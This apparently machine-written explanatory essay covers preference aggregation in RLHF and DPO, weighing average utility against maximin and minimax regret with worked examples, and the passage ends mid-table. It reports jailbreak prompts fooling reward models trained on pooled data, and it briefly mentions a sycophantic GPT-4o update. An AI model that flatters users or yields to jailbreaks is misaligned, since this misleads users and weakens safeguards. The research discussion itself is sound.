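Siththaranjan and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a real training dataset. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The raters differed in their instructions and not necessarily in their tastes, but the statistical problem is the same because the pooled data don't record which standard each rater used.

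### Short, medium or long?

Shirali and colleagues' clearest example is about summary length. A third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The table adds each summary's win rate against the other two, its lowest utility and its largest regret.

| Summary | Want long | Want short | Slightly prefer medium | Average | Win rate | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
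|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% | 1 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% | 0 | 4 |

Short and long tie for the highest average, but DPO ranks medium first. Two of the three types prefer medium to short by one point, and 73% of people in those types choose medium. The remaining type prefers short by three points, and 95% of people in that type choose short. The three-point preference counts for less than three times as much as a one-point preference, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows.

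Medium's lead in win rate is tiny, but DPO still produces a very different policy from training on the true average rewards. Suppose the reference policy produces all three lengths equally often and the penalty β is 0.1. A policy trained on the true average rewards would produce a medium summary less than 2% of the time, while a policy trained with DPO would produce one 36% of the time. If β were 0.01, the DPO figure would be 64%.

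Both worst-case rules also select medium if the developer must choose one length. Medium's lowest utility is 1, compared with 0 for the other lengths, and its largest regret is 3, compared with 4. The rules' agreement with pooled training is a coincidence, since in the panic-attack version of the blood-test example, pooled training selected the answer with the lowest minimum utility and the largest regret.

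Medium is no longer the minimax-regret choice if the developer can randomise. Under a coin flip between short and long, people who want short or long have an expected utility of 2, which is 2 points below their best. People who slightly prefer medium get 0, which is 1 point below their best. The largest expected regret therefore falls from 3 to 2, and the average stays at 1.33. Medium is still the maximin choice, because the coin flip gives people who prefer medium a utility of 0.

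### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

Pooled training also turns small differences in popularity into large differences in behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the size of the effect for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers the first, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at log(p / (1 − p)). RLHF and DPO multiply the reference policy's odds by e^(difference/β), so the trained model's odds are

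reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Training raises the ratio of the population's split to the power 1/β. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the majority's response about 98% of the time. With an 80/20 split, it does so 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100.

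A developer following the expected-utility rule wouldn't object to this by itself, since the rule is to give everyone the best response every time. The danger is that training amplifies the learned ranking even if it is wrong. In the offensive-response example, 56% of raters choose that response, and with β = 0.1 the trained assistant would give it 92% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called soft preference learning. The usual penalty both keeps responses close to the reference policy's and keeps them varied, and their method controls these two effects separately. When the setting for variety, α, equals 1 and the reference policy is neutral, a 60/40 split among raters becomes a 60/40 split in the model's responses. They found that the method worked best somewhere between this and ordinary training, because quality fell when they increased variety too much. Some amplification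 of the majority preference may also be useful. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error, which a majority vote would filter out.

Matching the population's split doesn't maximise the average either. If 60% of users want one answer and 40% want the other, and the assistant cannot tell them apart, randomising in those proportions gives 52% of users the answer they want, while always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60%.

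### How far below the best average?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's **distortion** as the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They take the worst case over all possible populations and assume unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it can produce a policy with half the highest achievable average utility.

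Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by a number k, so a higher k means that people choose their preferred response more reliably. Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty β in RLHF. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. Their bounds use the quantity

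D = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 when k is 4.6 and close to k/2 when k is large.

| Training method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one choice per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | Exactly D | Exactly D |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D²; at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k, or without limit |

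The first row means some loss is unavoidable with this kind of data. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which raters split evenly on every pair. Suppose k = 4.6 and about 19% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so raters choose the special response half the time. Its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other response, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. A method given two or more choices from each user might find it, but the same bound still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every alternative.

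*Nash learning from human feedback* trains without a reward model. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. Those other policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the distortion of Nash learning cannot exceed D. With k at 4.6, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average. RLHF guarantees only 18%, and that figure assumes no limit on how far the policy can move.

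With such a limit, RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most users love *c* and find *a* barely acceptable, while a tiny minority loves *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, so the scores the reward model gives *a* and *b* depend mainly on how each compares with *c*. The minority's votes can put *b* slightly ahead of *a*, although *a* has a far higher average. If the reference policy almost never produces *c*, the choice is between *a* and *b*, and training favours *b*. The distortion is unbounded if the developer's choice of the first response in a pair affects which second response raters see.

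These are worst cases, and an ordinary population could lose much less. In the exponential example, the comparisons use a very different mix of responses from the one the reference policy would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match. The bounds also don't show how the remaining utility is divided between groups.

### What extra data would reveal the average?

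*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one two-way choice per user cannot reveal the mix of user types, however many users there are. Suppose half of all users assign long, medium and short replies rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half assign them −3, 0 and 3. Users would then split 50/50 on every pair of replies, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

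Asking each user to pick the best of three responses distinguishes the two populations. In the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e^reward. A third of users pick medium if nobody cares about length, but only about 5% do if users are polarised.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that three-way choices can identify the whole distribution of preferences, even with one choice per user. The theorem has several conditions:

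- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style.
- The responses vary enough on all of those features.
- The prompts and responses shown to a user don't depend on the user's type.
- Very extreme preferences are rare enough, as they are in most common distributions.

It also assumes infinitely many users, so it doesn't establish how many three-way choices a developer needs to collect. Two-way choices could also identify a person's preferences, but each person would have to make at least as many varied choices as the reward model has features, and a realistic reward model has a great many features.

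Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. They used a method that sorts users into types while training a separate model for each type. With one choice per user, offering three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known reached between 71% and 77%, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing accuracy. They also trained a single policy to keep the largest regret small.

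When raters can choose only "A" or "B", their disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, other answers they had no way to give, or both. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines which of these explains it.

**Linked labels.** Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be improved if the developer knows which pairs of choices came from the same person. The developer can use these pairs to measure how consistently individuals choose, and from that estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Adding this variance to DPO's formula partly corrects for the bend in the logistic curve, but the correction is approximate and can overshoot. In the original blood-test example, 73% of raters choose Full over Plain. The uncorrected formula predicts 77%, and the corrected one predicts 64%.

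Developers could go further and collect a choice from every type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO can then learn the policy with the best average, apart from the usual penalty, by using only the pairs on which all the types agree. This works because the odds of everyone choosing B rather than everyone choosing A are the product of the types' separate odds:

e^(Δ₁) × e^(Δ₂) × … × e^(Δₙ) = e^(n × average Δ)

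In the summary example, the three types agree on short over medium 2.7 times as often as they agree on medium over short, which correctly shows that short has the higher average. But they agree on only 9% of these comparisons, and the rest are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, any training objective of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

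They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types who cared only about length. The trained model's ranking agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, up from 67.4% with ordinary DPO. For a reward model, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the test left out the method's main drawback, because the researchers kept drawing new choices for each pair until all three types agreed. A developer who knows the types can avoid wasting data by training a reward model for each one, averaging their scores and relabelling the data with the averages. This requires training and storing several models.

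**Response times.** People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover the average from anonymous two-way choices. It relies on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger. Ignoring the response times reduces the model to Bradley–Terry.

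In the example of the offensive response, offended raters would, under the model, decide about five times as fast as the others on average. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that converts each response time into a weight, positive or negative depending on the choice. As the data grow, the average of these weights approaches the true average difference in utility, even if each rater makes only one choice. With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1, below the minimum that Gölz and colleagues proved for choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that has to adapt to new users from a few examples, where two-way labels alone are not always enough but adding response times solves the problem.

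Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. The method's estimates scored about 0.998 for similarity to the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard Bradley–Terry fit levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is consistent but small, and choosing between sums of money is much simpler than comparing two long replies, where much of the response time is spent reading. Standard training datasets don't yet record response times, although Echenique and colleagues say recording them would cost almost nothing.

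The method also assumes that all raters have the same threshold, meaning that they are equally cautious. If being upset makes anxious patients slower to decide, the method can therefore still underweight them, as choice data alone can.

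## What does it mean to protect the worst-off group?

Maximin rules out choosing Full in the blood-test example, which would leave anxious people with nothing. A developer who went by average utility would choose Full even if they knew the true average for every answer.

People defend maximin on two grounds. The first is caution, since a developer who has no trustworthy prior should guard against the worst case. The second is justice, since the worst-off have the strongest claim to a better outcome, however few they are. Critics have often conflated the two, but Rawls (1974) wrote in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things".

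Better estimates of what share of users belongs to each type weaken the argument from caution but do not affect the argument from justice. The argument from justice is difficult to apply because a developer must first decide how to compare different people's well-being and how to divide users into groups.

### Caution without a prior

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes Wald's aim as results that are uniformly satisfactory whatever the true state of the world, and calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative". A developer launching an assistant in a new country, with no idea who will use it, could use this reasoning to choose Brief, which guarantees every sender a utility of at least 4. If the developer then learned from a survey that 1% of senders were anxious, they could no longer use Wald's argument to justify ignoring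 each group's share of senders.

Rawls also used maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, but only in one imaginary situation. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), representatives choose principles for their society from behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing the social position, talents or beliefs of the people they represent. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, gives three conditions that make maximin a sensible guide for them:

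- They have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- The minimum that maximin guarantees is satisfactory, so they care little about getting more.
- The alternatives all have worst outcomes far below that minimum, which nobody could accept.

Rawls argued that the choice between his principles and average utility meets the last two conditions to a high degree. His principles guarantee everyone basic rights, while a society that maximised average utility might restrict a small minority's religious freedom if the majority gained enough.

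The blood-test example is a poor fit. The developer has an estimate of the shares. The guaranteed minimum of 4 is well below what clinicians and other adults could have had, so they care a lot about getting more. The worst outcome under Plain is 3, only one point below the minimum. Even if Full caused panic attacks, that would be a reason to reject Full, not to prefer Brief to Plain.

### Priority when the shares are known

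The *difference principle* is the part of Rawls's theory that most closely resembles maximin. It permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls says that the argument for it doesn't rely on the maximin rule, and that his failure to explain this was a serious fault in the 1971 book. The argument relies instead on reciprocity, the idea that people who gain more should do so on terms that also benefit those who gain less. He considers this argument less conclusive than his case for basic liberties.

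The argument from reciprocity holds even when people know how large each group is. Suppose everyone knows that 10% of senders are anxious. Moving from Plain to Full gives each clinician 3 more points and takes 3 from each anxious person, and the anxious people get nothing in return. They could reasonably object to this change even though they know they are a small minority.

Rawls, however, intended his principles for what he called the *basic structure* of society, not for products. This structure includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the economy and the family. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth, and people can rarely leave them. Firms, universities and churches must respect the limits that just institutions set, but Rawls left their internal rules to separate principles of "local justice". He warned against assuming that principles suited to the basic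 structure also suit associations in general.

His least advantaged group is also different from the worst-off group in the blood-test table. He identified it by income and wealth over a whole life, among people with equal liberties and fair opportunities. He deliberately left out happiness and the satisfaction of preferences, so a wealthy executive who panics over a test result wouldn't belong to it.

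A defender could reply that Rawls left the boundaries of the basic structure open. If an assistant became most people's main source of medical or legal advice, it might affect their lives as deeply as some public institutions do. That could justify guaranteeing every group a decent standard of help, but the defender would need a further argument to show that the developer must always choose the answer that leaves the worst-off group best off.

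### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose someone can choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that they would have to fly to. Under maximin, they should stay in New York because the plane might crash. Harsanyi also described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Giving priority to the worse-off patient means treating the one with cancer, who would gain only a few months.

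Rawls agreed that using maximin for every uncertain choice would be "simply irrational". He defended it only for the choice behind the veil of ignorance, which is permanent and which the representatives make as trustees for other people's basic rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares their caution to buying insurance, which doesn't require an unusual fear of risk. The antibiotic case would fall under local justice, so the difference principle wouldn't decide it.

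Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about morality, not about a technical question in decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility counts toward a single total. Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy and reciprocity. Better estimates of how many users are anxious would therefore not settle the disagreement.

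Rawls's reply does little to support using maximin to choose a default. The developer has some evidence about each group's share of users, can change the default in the next update, and is usually deciding something less important than basic rights, so Harsanyi's objection still applies to most requests.

### Less extreme forms of priority

*Leximin* extends maximin by breaking ties. If two options are equally good for the worst-off, it ranks them by how good they are for the next worst-off, and so on. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, gives the example of three people who could receive 6, 6 and 2, or 55, 5 and 2. Maximin ranks the two distributions equally, but leximin ranks the first higher because its second-lowest figure is 6 instead of 5, even though its total is 14 instead of 62. Shenoy and Martin trace this version to Rawls's 1971 book.

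In the blood-test example, leximin and maximin both select Brief. If better wording raised Plain's utility for anxious people from 3 to 4, the two answers would tie on their lowest utility, and leximin would select Plain.

*Prioritarian* rules give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, without making that weight absolute. The developer passes each utility through a function g that rises more slowly as utility increases, then averages the results:

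choose a to maximise Σₜ p(t) × g(u(a, t))

Another approach is to average utility over only the worst-off fraction of senders, such as the lowest 20%. In finance, the same calculation over the worst fraction of possible losses is called conditional value at risk. For Full, the lowest 20% is all the anxious people, with utility 0, and an equal number of other adults, with utility 8, so the average is 4.

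| Quantity to maximise | Full | Plain | Brief | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest utility (maximin) | 0 | 3 | 4 | Brief |
| Average over the worst-off 10% | 0 | 3 | 4 | Brief |
| Average over the worst-off 20% | 4 | 5 | 4 | Plain |
| Average over the worst-off 50% | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4 | Full |
| Average of cube roots | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.60 | Plain |
| Average of square roots | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.02 | Full |

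Brief has the highest average when the fraction is below about 13%, Plain when it is between 13% and 40%, and Full when it is above 40%. These rules avoid maximin's most extreme results, but the developer must decide how much priority to give the worst-off, and that decision can determine the answer. Unlike maximin, these rules also require the shares, so a developer with no prior cannot use them.

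### Comparing levels of well-being

Adding 5 to every utility for anxious people moved the maximin choice from Brief to Plain because it changed who was worst off. The original table implied that an anxious person reading the plain answer was worse off than a clinician reading it, and the extra 5 points reversed that order.

Sen (1974) describes the simplest version of Rawls's rule as maximising "the welfare level of the worst off person". This rule requires *level comparability*, meaning that it must make sense to say that one person is better or worse off than another. In 1977, the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out what information each kind of rule requires by asking which changes to the utility numbers leave its ranking the same.

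- **Sums and averages** keep the same ranking if the developer multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds a different constant for each type. They need a common unit but no common zero.
- **Maximin and leximin** keep the same ranking if the developer applies the same increasing function to every utility. They need to know who is worse off, but not by how much.

In the blood-test example, taking the cube root of every utility leaves Brief as the maximin choice but changes the option with the highest average from Full to Plain. Prioritarian rules require even more information than maximin or averaging, because the effect of g depends on the utility level and the size of each gain still matters.

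Rawls avoided having to measure happiness by comparing people's shares of *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. A developer could similarly compare users by outcomes that mean much the same for everyone. For a blood-test answer, these might include whether readers understood the result and whether those who needed a doctor saw one. Such measures would make it easier to compare how well off users are, but they would miss a sleepless night or a panic attack unless the developer also measured distress.

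### Who draws the groups?

Suppose the developer has no data on health anxiety and counts the anxious people as part of the other adults. The combined group's utility is the average for its members, weighted by their numbers. For Full, this is

(0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.7 = 6.9

| Response | Clinicians | Everyone else | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Plain answer with guidance | 7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
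| Brief answer with a referral | 4 | 4.1 | 4 |

Maximin now selects Full, the answer worth nothing to the anxious people, even though no sender's utility has changed. The overall averages are still 7.8, 6.6 and 4.1, because weighting the combined groups by size leaves the average over everyone the same.

Adding a group can change the choice too. Suppose a few people need treatment the same day but would ignore a referral. For them, Full is worth 5, Plain 6 and Brief 1. If the developer adds them to the original three groups as a fourth, the lowest utilities become 0 for Full, 3 for Plain and 1 for Brief, so maximin selects Plain. A developer could therefore get any of the three answers by choosing the groups. In practice, developers usually decide which groups to measure, and methods such as group DRO, which train a model on its worst-served group, start from that list.

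Defining a user type as people who rank the responses alike prevents the first problem, since anxious people and other adults rank them differently. But a developer can apply that definition only after learning how people rank the responses. In practice, developers may have to group people by age, language, occupation or other recorded characteristics, which can hide large differences within a group.

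A developer can also miss the worst-off people by checking only one characteristic at a time. Suppose half of all senders are anxious and half are reading in a second language, with equal numbers in each of the four combinations. A reply is worth 10 to people with neither characteristic, 7 to people with one and 0 to people with both. Anxious people average 3.5, and so do second-language readers. A developer who applied maximin to those categories alone would choose this reply over one worth 3 to everyone, but applying it to the four combinations would reverse the choice.

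Checking every combination of characteristics soon produces too many groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, and many will contain very few people. Small samples produce noisy estimates, and maximin depends on the lowest one. If 1,000 groups all had a true utility of 7 and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate would typically be about 3.8. The developer would then change the default to help a group whose estimate was low only by chance.

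Protecting a very small group can also greatly lower the total score, even when the estimates are perfect. If one sender in a million is anxious, choosing Brief over Plain raises that person's score by 2 points and lowers the others' scores by about 3 million points in total. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off can accept this, but it is much harder to defend for a routine request than for a question of basic rights.

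Rawls avoided fixed groups by defining the least advantaged as whoever has the least under a given arrangement, so the group's members can change between arrangements. He made an exception where institutions use characteristics such as race or sex to assign unequal rights or opportunities. Averaging over the worst-off fraction of senders also avoids named groups. The developer would still need to know how utility varies between individuals, and an average over the worst-off 10% could hide severe harm to one person in a thousand. A developer who does use named groups could make it harder to choose ones that favour a particular result by consulting the people affected and fixing the list before seeing how each answer performs.

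### Making others worse off

Critics of equality often raise the *levelling-down objection*, which is that making some people worse off without making anyone better off can't be an improvement, even if it makes people more equal. Maximin doesn't recommend such a change, but it can rank the outcomes before and after it equally. For example, an answer worth 4 to everyone ties with one worth 10 to clinicians, 8 to other adults and 4 to anxious people. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the second answer.

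A related objection applies to leximin too. It would rank an answer worth 4.1 to everyone above the one worth 10, 8 and 4, because the worst-off would gain a tenth of a point. In the original example, choosing Brief instead of Plain lowers utility by 3 points for each of 900 senders and raises it by 2 points for each of the other 100. The lowest utility rises from 3 to 4, but the 900 senders who now have a utility of 4 would be better off under either of the other answers.

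Rawls considered cases in which a tiny loss to one group would allow a huge gain to another. He replied that such cases are very unlikely in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunities, where open competition, for example, prevents highly trained people from securing very large rewards that do little for anyone else. He also insisted that a counterexample must meet all the assumptions of his theory. This reply doesn't transfer easily to an AI assistant's default, because no market or tax system connects what clinicians gain from an answer with what anxious people lose.

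A better reply in defence of maximin for defaults is that the table may exaggerate the clinicians' loss. A clinician who gets a brief answer can ask for more detail, but an anxious person can't unread a frightening one. If so, the developer should correct the utilities before applying any rule, and the other senders might then lose much less under Brief.

### When evidence makes no difference

Another objection is to using maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who knows the average utility of the current policy but not that of a proposed one. Utility ranges from 0 to 1, and everyone votes for the policy that gives them more of it. The planner sees the votes but not how strongly people feel.

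Suppose the current default gives every user a utility of 0.5, and 90% vote for a new one. Those users must get more than 0.5 from the new default, but perhaps only slightly more, and the other 10% might get 0. The new average could therefore be anywhere from just above 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to just below 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Maximin favours the current default because 0.45 is lower than the known 0.5. The result would be the same if 99% voted for the new default, because the lowest possible average would be 0.495. Manski shows that the minimax-regret rule would favour switching in both cases.

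Other kinds of evidence can have as little effect. Manski notes that a planner who uses maximin to choose between treatments will make the same choice whatever the results of a randomised trial. Savage complained in 1951 that maximin can leave someone acting "as though he were in complete ignorance" after any amount of relevant experimentation.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) gives a general condition under which keeping the current policy is a maximin choice, whatever the data show. The condition is that the current policy's worst possible result occurs in a situation where the new policy would be no better. In that situation, no way of using the data could produce a better result than the current policy, and always keeping the current policy guarantees at least that result. If the results of both policies are unknown and could be arbitrarily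 bad, every way of choosing typically has the same worst case, so maximin gives no guidance.

Defenders can reply that the planner is considering too many possibilities. Eisenhauer and colleagues apply maximin only to the possibilities that the data don't reject at a chosen level of confidence. More evidence usually narrows that range, which can change the choice. This would help a developer whose uncertainty came from a small trial, but not in the voting example, where even a vote by every user wouldn't show how strong their preferences are. The developer would need to find out how much the dissatisfied 10% stood to lose.

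Keeping the old policy is sometimes right, as it would have been with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But a developer who followed maximin with so little information would also reject good updates, including ones that would help the worst-off group.

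## What does minimising the largest regret do differently?

Maximin bases the default on the group with the lowest utility, even when no response would help that group much. Minimax regret gives little influence to a group that fares badly whatever the assistant does, unless the choice of response makes a real difference to it.

Suppose written answers barely help anxious people, so that Full is worth 0 to them, Plain 0.1 and Brief 0.2. Maximin still selects Brief, because 0.2 is the highest of the three minimums. Each clinician gets 6 points less under Brief than under Full, and each other adult gets 4 less, while each anxious person gets only 0.2 more. The largest regrets are now 0.2 for Full, 3 for Plain and 6 for Brief, so minimax regret selects Full.

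Anyone who gives priority to the worst-off may dislike minimising the largest regret, because regret doesn't measure how badly off people are. Under the original Plain answer, for example, the rule gives priority to clinicians over anxious people.

### Baselines and units

Adding the same number to all of a group's utilities leaves its regrets unchanged, which is why choice data can support a minimax-regret policy but not a maximin one. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call this property "bonus invariance", meaning that a bonus or penalty shouldn't change the choice if it is the same for every option. Two developers using minimax regret will therefore choose the same default if they agree on how much each response helps, even if they disagree about how miserable anxious people are in general.

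They must also agree on the unit. Multiplying the anxious column by a number s changes the anxious regrets to 5s for Full, 2s for Plain and 0 for Brief, but leaves the other groups' regrets unchanged.

| Scale of the anxious group's utilities | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 of the original | Full |
| Between 0.6 and 3 times the original | Plain |
| Above 3 times the original | Brief |

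A developer who halves the anxious group's numbers gets the clinicians' favourite response, and one who quadruples them gets the anxious group's favourite. Scoring every group's best response 1 and its worst 0 would remove the choice of unit, but it would also give a mild preference about tone as much weight as a panic attack.

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that the usual mathematical justification for minimax regret also requires comparing utilities between groups, because it assumes that the groups' possible utilities overlap. If everything that could happen to one group were worse than anything that could happen to another, the same axioms would permit a rule that ignored one of the groups. In the blood-test table, the ranges overlap only between 4 and 5.

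Evidence that makes no difference under maximin can also change the decision under minimax regret. In the voting problem from the previous section, where utility runs from 0 to 1, Manski shows that minimax regret favours the new default exactly when its vote share exceeds the current average utility. If everyone gets 0.8 from the current default and 70% vote for the replacement, the replacement's average could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94. Switching could lose as much as 0.24 and staying at most 0.14, so the planner stays. A vote of 85% would reverse the decision. An expected-utility planner whose best guess was the middle of the possible range would make the same choices.

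### From an average to a guarantee

Average regret ranks responses exactly as average utility does because the best available utilities don't depend on which response the developer gives:

Σₜ p(t) × regret(a, t) = Σₜ p(t) × max_b u(b, t) − Σₜ p(t) × u(a, t)

The first term on the right is the same for every response, 8.3 in the blood-test example, so it can't affect the choice.

In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) reviews how econometricians choose policies from data, mostly by minimax regret since 2004, and suggests thinking of regret as compensation. Suppose the developer had to pay each sender the difference in value between the best response for that sender and the one given. Under Full, the average payment would be 0.5 points per sender at the actual shares, but it could reach 5 if every sender were anxious. Under Plain, it would be 1.7 at the actual shares and could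 never exceed 3. Minimax regret prefers Plain to Full because its largest possible payment is smaller, even though its expected payment is larger.

A developer who can randomise can lower the ceiling further. Suppose the assistant gives Full with probability f and Plain otherwise. Clinicians then have an expected regret of 3(1 − f), and anxious people have one of 5f + 2(1 − f). The first falls as f rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

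3 − 3f = 2 + 3f, which gives f = 1/6

Full with probability 1/6 and Plain with probability 5/6 gives both groups an expected regret of 2.5. Other adults have only 0.83.

No policy can bring the largest regret below 2.5. The proof uses an imaginary population, half clinicians and half anxious people, in which the average regret is 2.5 for Full, 2.5 for Plain and 3 for Brief. Any mixture of the three therefore has an average regret of at least 2.5, so at least one group must have a regret of 2.5 or more. This population is the *least favourable prior* for minimax regret, meaning that even someone who knew the mix of types and maximised expected utility could do no better than the worst-case rule guarantees.

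The same method solves the problem for maximin. If the assistant gives Plain with probability s and Brief otherwise, clinicians and other adults expect 4 + 3s and anxious people expect 5 − 2s. At s = 1/5, every group expects 4.6. The least favourable prior has 60% anxious people. The remaining 40% can be clinicians, other adults or both, since the two groups value Plain equally and Brief equally. Under this prior, Plain and Brief both average 4.6 and Full averages at most 4, so no mix of the three responses can guarantee every group more than 4.6.

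| Policy | Clinicians | Other adults | Anxious people | Average at actual shares | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Plain | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Full 1/6, Plain 5/6 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Brief | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Plain 1/5, Brief 4/5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Anxious people make up 10% of the actual senders. Minimax regret guards against a population in which they are half, and maximin against one in which they are 60%. The two rules therefore give anxious people similar weight, but they choose very different defaults. This is because minimax regret also gives weight to clinicians, who lose most when the answer gets shorter, and measures how far each group's result falls short of the best that group could get.

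Both imaginary populations describe the actual users poorly. The one for minimax regret contains no ordinary adults, although they send 60% of the messages. Opocher reports a similar complaint in econometrics, where the cases that determine the worst-case guarantee are often implausible, and suggests excluding those the data have since ruled out. This helps a developer who uses the rule as a precaution because each group's share of users is unknown. But a developer who thinks every group deserves a decent answer, whatever its size, has no reason to care that the least favourable prior is unrealistic.

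### Should users face a lottery?

Compared with giving everyone Plain, the randomised minimax-regret policy lowers anxious people's expected utility from 3 to 2.5 and raises clinicians' by half a point. Out of 1,000 senders, about 17 anxious people would receive the full answer, which has no value for them.

Whether this lowers the largest regret depends on when the developer measures it. Before the draw, every anxious person has an expected regret of 2.5. After the draw, 17 of them have a regret of 5, while under Plain nobody's regret exceeds 3. A developer who considers each person's complaint separately, and bases it on the reply that person actually received, should choose Plain.

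Lotteries look better when several groups conflict and any one response, used every time, fails one of them completely. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies a controller that decides whether a language model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. Like a default, the controller must treat different situations alike when it receives the same input in each. In one example with three situations, asking is wrong in the first, refusing in the second and helping in the third, with a loss of 1 each time. Any single choice therefore has a largest regret of 1, while choosing each with probability 1/3 reduces the largest expected regret to 1/3. If the situations are equally common, though, a third of the replies are wrong either way, and the lottery only changes who bears the mistakes.

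Li and Shen also give an illustrative example, selected afterwards, that uses real human ratings. A small language model received two requests that looked identical to the controller. One was about an acknowledgment and an accessible meeting, and the other asked for fabricated supporting documents. The table gives the losses from the human ratings, where 0 is best.

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
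|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible meeting | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

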